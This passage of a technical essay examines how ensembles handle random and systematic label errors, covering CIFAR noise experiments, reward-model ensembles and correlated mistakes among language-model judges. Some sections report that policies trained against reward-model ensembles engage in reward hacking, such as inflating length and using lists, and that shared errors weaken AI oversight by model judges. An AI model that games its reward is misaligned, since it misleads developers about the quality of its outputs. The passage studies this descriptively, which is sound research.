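Their method makes the members differ on purpose. In every batch, the first of five members trains only on the half of the examples with the highest losses, the fifth trains on all of them, and the other three train on fractions in between. This sounds risky with noisy labels, because mislabelled examples usually have high losses, and boosting fails by concentrating on them.

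Wang and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, then measured how well each ensemble's uncertainty distinguished CIFAR-10 test pictures from photographs of house numbers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Wrong labels | Ensemble | Mean accuracy of members | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary members | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| 10% | Members trained on different shares | 90.3% | 92.2% |
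| 20% | Ordinary members | 84.4% | 83.7% |
| 20% | Members trained on different shares | 84.7% | 88.9% |

Both ensembles used probability ranges. At 20% noise their members were almost equally accurate, yet detection differed by five points, so better members cannot explain much of the gain. A control that gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples scored only 83.8%, which suggests that choosing high-loss examples mattered.

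The test measured the detection of unfamiliar pictures, so it still doesn't show that diversity protects accuracy. Choosing high-loss examples may have changed the kind of disagreement as well as its amount. At 20% noise, another credal method had slightly more accurate members (85.0%) and was better at detecting pictures of clothing (93.3% against 89.8%).

With 20% label noise, the member trained on the half of the examples with the highest losses reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the member trained on all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels produce erratic losses and so do not dominate the selection for long. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of co-teaching, which keeps the examples with the smallest losses. Wang and colleagues did not report how many of the selected labels were wrong.

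### A fair comparison

Settling the dispute requires giving a single network the same resources as the ensemble. On a fixed noisy dataset, five networks take about as much compute to train and run as one network with five times as many parameters, for the same number of passes through the data. Each side should also have its own learning rate, weight penalty, augmentation and stopping point, chosen using the same number of trial runs and a small set of verified labels. Copying the single network's settings to the members would put the ensemble at a disadvantage, because larger ensembles do best with weaker penalties on each member. Both sides should use moving averages.

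The experiment also has to change diversity without changing the members' accuracy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' work on late branching offers a way to do this. They trained one model part of the way, then made copies that continued separately with the remaining data in different orders. By their fitted formula, the share of diversity lost compared with fully independent runs is:

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

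Members that share the first 1% of training lose about 11% of the diversity, and members that share the first half lose about 63%. Each member still completes a full training run, so the members should be about equally accurate wherever they branch, though the experiment would have to check this. It would also have to measure the loss of diversity with noisy labels, because the formula behind these figures comes from language models trained on ordinary text.

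By the formula for classification, greater diversity must lower the ensemble's loss if the members' mean loss stays the same. The open questions are how much diversity the wrong labels add and whether the resulting gain exceeds the larger network's. Running the comparison with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels wrong would answer both. If the ensemble's lead over the larger network grows with the noise and shrinks when the members share more of their training, diversity would be providing protection that size and regularisation do not. If the larger network does as well at every noise rate, the ensemble is only another way to use the same computation.

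## What happens when the label errors are systematic?

An ensemble and a larger network learn from the same labels, so neither has an obvious defence against consistent errors in them. Most of the experiments described so far used randomly flipped labels, but systematic errors have a pattern that a network can learn, and every member of an ensemble may learn it.

### A vote among eleven models

Suppose eleven models choose between two classes and each is wrong on 30% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six err on the same input, which happens about 8% of the time.

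Suppose wrong labels cause all eleven models to make the same mistake on 15% of inputs. Each model also errs independently on 17.6% of the other inputs, which keeps its total error at 30%. The vote is then wrong on the whole 15% and on about 0.6% of the rest, for a total of about 15.5%. Adding models can remove only the half a percentage point that comes from independent errors.

Voting can increase the error on some inputs even if the models only tend to be wrong on the same ones. In the last row of the table, each model has an 80% chance of error on a fifth of the inputs and a 17.5% chance on the others. Voting raises the error on that fifth from 80% to 99%.

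| How the mistakes fall | One model | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 7.8% | under 0.01% |
| All models wrong on the same 15% of inputs | 30% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Each model usually wrong on the same 20% of inputs | 30% | 20.2% | 20.0% |

Whether systematic label errors mislead an ensemble depends on how common the wrong label is among similar examples. A network that has not memorised individual labels gives each class a probability close to that label's frequency among similar pictures. If 30% of blurred trucks are labelled "automobile", the ensemble's members still give "truck" the higher probability. If 60% are, every member gives "automobile" the higher probability, and so does their average. Bagging doesn't help, because each resample contains about the same 60%, and partition aggregation guarantees predictions only when far fewer labels are wrong.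 A dataset with 10% of its labels wrong can therefore do more lasting damage than one with 40%, if the 10% all fall on one recognisable kind of picture.

Reward models are more vulnerable to systematic errors because their scores matter as well as their rankings. Under the usual model of preferences, if raters choose the better of two answers with probability p, the gap between the answers' scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). If a bias among raters lowers p from 0.8 to 0.6, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.41. If p falls to 0.4, the gap becomes −0.41, and the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score.

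### Artificial and human errors on the same images

Wei and colleagues also compared human and artificial labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using methods that train two networks. About 40% of the labels were wrong in each case.

| Method | CIFAR-10, artificial | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, artificial | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
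| Co-teaching+ (two networks) | 85.9% | 83.3% | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| DivideMix (two networks) | 92.9% | 92.6% | 71.8% | 71.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the two-network methods did better relative to ordinary training on human label errors than on artificial ones. Co-teaching+ was slightly worse than ordinary training on the artificial labels but 5.6 percentage points better on the human ones. On CIFAR-100, the type of noise made little difference to any of the three methods.

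The likely reason is that the right label was still the most common one for most kinds of picture. People confused trucks and automobiles most often, and even then they swapped the labels only about 25% to 30% of the time. In CIFAR-100, however, "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar" each had a wrong label that outnumbered the right one. We can't expect combining networks trained on those labels to recover the right labels for these classes. Some of the "errors" are also debatable. For example, a picture of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but many people would call it "man".

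The two-network methods lost their advantage on correct CIFAR-100 labels. Co-teaching+ was 5.7 points less accurate than ordinary training, and DivideMix was only 0.2 points more accurate. A second network is unnecessary for resisting human labeling errors. The single-network version of Liu and colleagues' early-learning method was 1.6 points more accurate on the noisiest human CIFAR-10 labels than on the artificial ones.

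These methods select or correct labels, so the comparison does not show the effect of plain averaging. In experiments by Stern and colleagues, averaging gained 5 to 13 points on CIFAR-10 with random noise but only about 2 points on each of two datasets with real errors. The datasets differ in other ways, so the type of noise may explain only part of the difference.

### Reward models that share mistakes

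Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models differ when they learn from the same human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models built from the same pretrained model with ensembles built from different ones.

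The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data, but they differed more on answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked an answer scored it higher than the others did, so they tended to overrate the same answers.

Reward models with 3 billion parameters, the largest tested, picked the best of several summaries. An even bigger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with those of the original language model. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members shared pretraining did, and 90% when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. Ensembles with separately pretrained members were also the least prone to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

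The bigger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the mistakes it was meant to detect. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that was not trained on those data, they found more reward hacking.

Separate pretraining did not remove the errors that every member made:

- In training for helpful answers, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
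- Summaries doubled in length, as one would expect from the warning of Ramé and colleagues that averaging cannot remove a liking for length that all reward models share. They also copied longer passages from the original post.
- In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The list result is particularly informative because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels were not biased towards them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model towards answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models make the same mistakes when they extrapolate. Ensemble members can therefore share errors that did not come directly from the labels.

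*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* helps to explain how a small shared error can have a large effect. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/λ), up to a constant, where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose every reward model overrates lists by one point. Training then makes a list about 7 times more likely relative to an equally good answer in prose when λ = 0.5, and about 55 times when λ = 0.25. Averaging more reward models with the same error does not change these factors.

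### Ranking accuracy can hide the damage

Random errors in preference labels do little visible harm until they are common. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, but the models' predictions moved towards 50–50.

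The formula for the score gap explains both findings. Suppose raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, the better answer wins in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the data. That is still a majority, so the ranking stays the same, but the gap in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

Wenbin Wu measured the same effect in *Aligning to Illusions*. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the ranking accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points but more than halved the average gap in scores. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy would probably miss the smaller gap.

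Wu then tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by swapping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. The table shows how often each resulting reward model and a model trained on the original labels gave their highest scores to different answers.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs with a different preference |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
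| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Errors on close pairs did almost as much damage as choosing every label at random. Errors on clear pairs might have been expected to do more damage, since they contradict the model more strongly. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, but the experiment did not test this directly.

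Real labelling mistakes are probably concentrated on close pairs. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and many justified the choice they had not made. In a similar test, language models were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their first preference was weak. These experiments show that preferences can be unstable, but not how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Wu did not train ensembles, but members trained on the same swapped pairs would share a bias towards the wrong answer, so averaging them should not restore the lost signal.

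*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests "systematic shift noise," which is not systematic in the sense used here. The labels are grades from −3 to +3 that record which of two answers is better and by how much. The researchers moved a share of them up or down by one grade, choosing the direction at random. Even when they moved every label, the average score on a standard test was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Replacing labels with random grades did far more harm. The score fell to 0.757 with half of them replaced and to 0.532, near chance, with all of them replaced.

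A shift of one grade can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but cannot reverse a preference, and its direction does not depend on the content of the answers. The experiment therefore shows that reward models tolerate imprecise grading, but it gives no evidence that they tolerate raters who consistently favour long or flattering answers.

### When language models supply the labels

Developers increasingly use language models to label data and to judge other models. Using models from several companies should help if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do by comparing the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random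 choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13% agreement.

Suppose three judges vote on a question with four options and two of them are wrong. If the two choose their wrong answers at random, they agree and outvote the correct judge a third of the time. If they instead agree 60% of the time, they outvote the correct judge that often. When they disagree, the vote is a three-way tie.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even after controlling for company and architecture. Mistakes in the official answers could explain some of this. When the official answer is wrong, models that agree on the true answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one, and accurate models would do this most often.

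Kim and colleagues' measure shows whether two models choose the same wrong answer, but not how often they are wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers both:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues instead used a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may be more or less similar.

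They also fine-tuned small models on 15 language tasks, had them label data, and trained larger models on those labels. The small models were right 79.2% of the time on average. The larger models started at 75.1% and reached 82.5%, so they did not simply copy the small models' mistakes. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more, although much of that relationship disappeared after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

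Shared mistakes also distort evaluation. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. An ensemble's measured error will therefore be too low if its members share mistakes with the judge.

### What one label per example cannot reveal

Most preference datasets contain one judgement per comparison, which limits what any method can learn about individual labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated the limit for a favourable case. Suppose the true difference d between two answers' scores is known, and half of all labels are reversed. The best guess is that a label is reversed if it contradicts the true preference. This guess is wrong with probability:

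1/(1 + exp(|d|))

The guess fails because raters sometimes choose the worse answer on their own. If d = 2, they choose the better answer 88% of the time, so the guess is wrong 12% of the time. If d = 0, the guess is no better than a coin toss.

Finding every reversed label is much harder. Luo and colleagues proved that the best guesses will almost certainly find them all in a large dataset if every difference is at least slightly larger than ln n, where n is the number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons that is about 11.5, a difference at which raters would choose the worse answer only once in 100,000 times. If a fixed share of the comparisons are closer than some limit, the chance of finding every reversed label falls to zero as the dataset grows, whatever the method. An ensemble of any size can't avoid this, because all its members rely on the same single labels.

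Learning the general rule is easier than identifying each wrong label. Luo and colleagues' method gives each comparison a weight from 0 (reversed) to 1 (trusted) and estimates the weights while training the model. They proved that, for a simple linear model and large enough differences, the method finds the right direction of preference even when a fixed share of labels is reversed in a way that depends on content. But the initial fit must already point in the right direction, and strong systematic noise can prevent that. Reversing every preference and replacing every weight w with 1 − w would fit the data equally well, so only the assumption that most labels are correct favours one reading over the other.

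Several independent labels per example provide information that extra models cannot. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, proved that training on aggregated labels can lead to the best possible classifier in cases where training on single labels fails. For example, when ranking three or more items from paired comparisons, under a standard definition of the true ranking, no convex loss applied to single comparisons is guaranteed to recover that ranking. A squared loss on the pooled comparisons is guaranteed to recover it if each example has at least as many comparisons as items.

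However, the theorem assumes that annotators err independently given the example. As more of them vote, the result converges to their most common answer, which may be wrong. If 70% of people would recognise a blurred truck, a vote of three annotators is right 78% of the time and a vote of eleven 92%. If only 45% would recognise it and the rest would say "automobile", a vote of three is right 43% of the time and a vote of eleven 37%. Labels from several language models are a poor substitute for independent ones because the models often make the same mistakes.

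With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues reached 87.8% accuracy using the majority vote of three human labels per image, and 85.0% to 86.5% using single workers' labels. DivideMix reached about 95% either way, so the extra labels added little when the training method was strong.

### An experiment with real label errors

The same dataset would allow a direct test of how far ensembles help on real noise, because it has three workers' labels for every training image. Researchers could train ensembles of equal size in four ways:

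1. Every member learns from the same single set of workers' labels.
2. The members are divided equally among the three sets.
3. Every member learns from the majority vote of the three.
4. Every member learns from the official labels.

They would then repeat the first three with artificial labels that have the same transition matrix, drawn separately for each set so that the three sets have independent errors. If dividing the members among the sets helps about as much with human labels as with artificial ones, the workers' errors are close to independent, and experiments with random flips approximate real noise fairly well. If it helps much less, the workers tend to mislabel the same pictures. The ensemble of the second kind would then level off at a higher error with human labels than with artificial ones, and the difference would measure how much error the workers' shared mistakes add. Plain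 averaging should be tested separately from methods that correct labels.

For reward models, the equivalent test would need several independent judgements of each comparison and ensemble members that were pretrained separately. People who had not labelled the training data would have to judge the final answers, because a reward model trained on the same preferences could share the members' errors. Tracking the length of answers and the share formatted as lists would show whether each ensemble had removed a preference its members shared or only the errors that differed between them.
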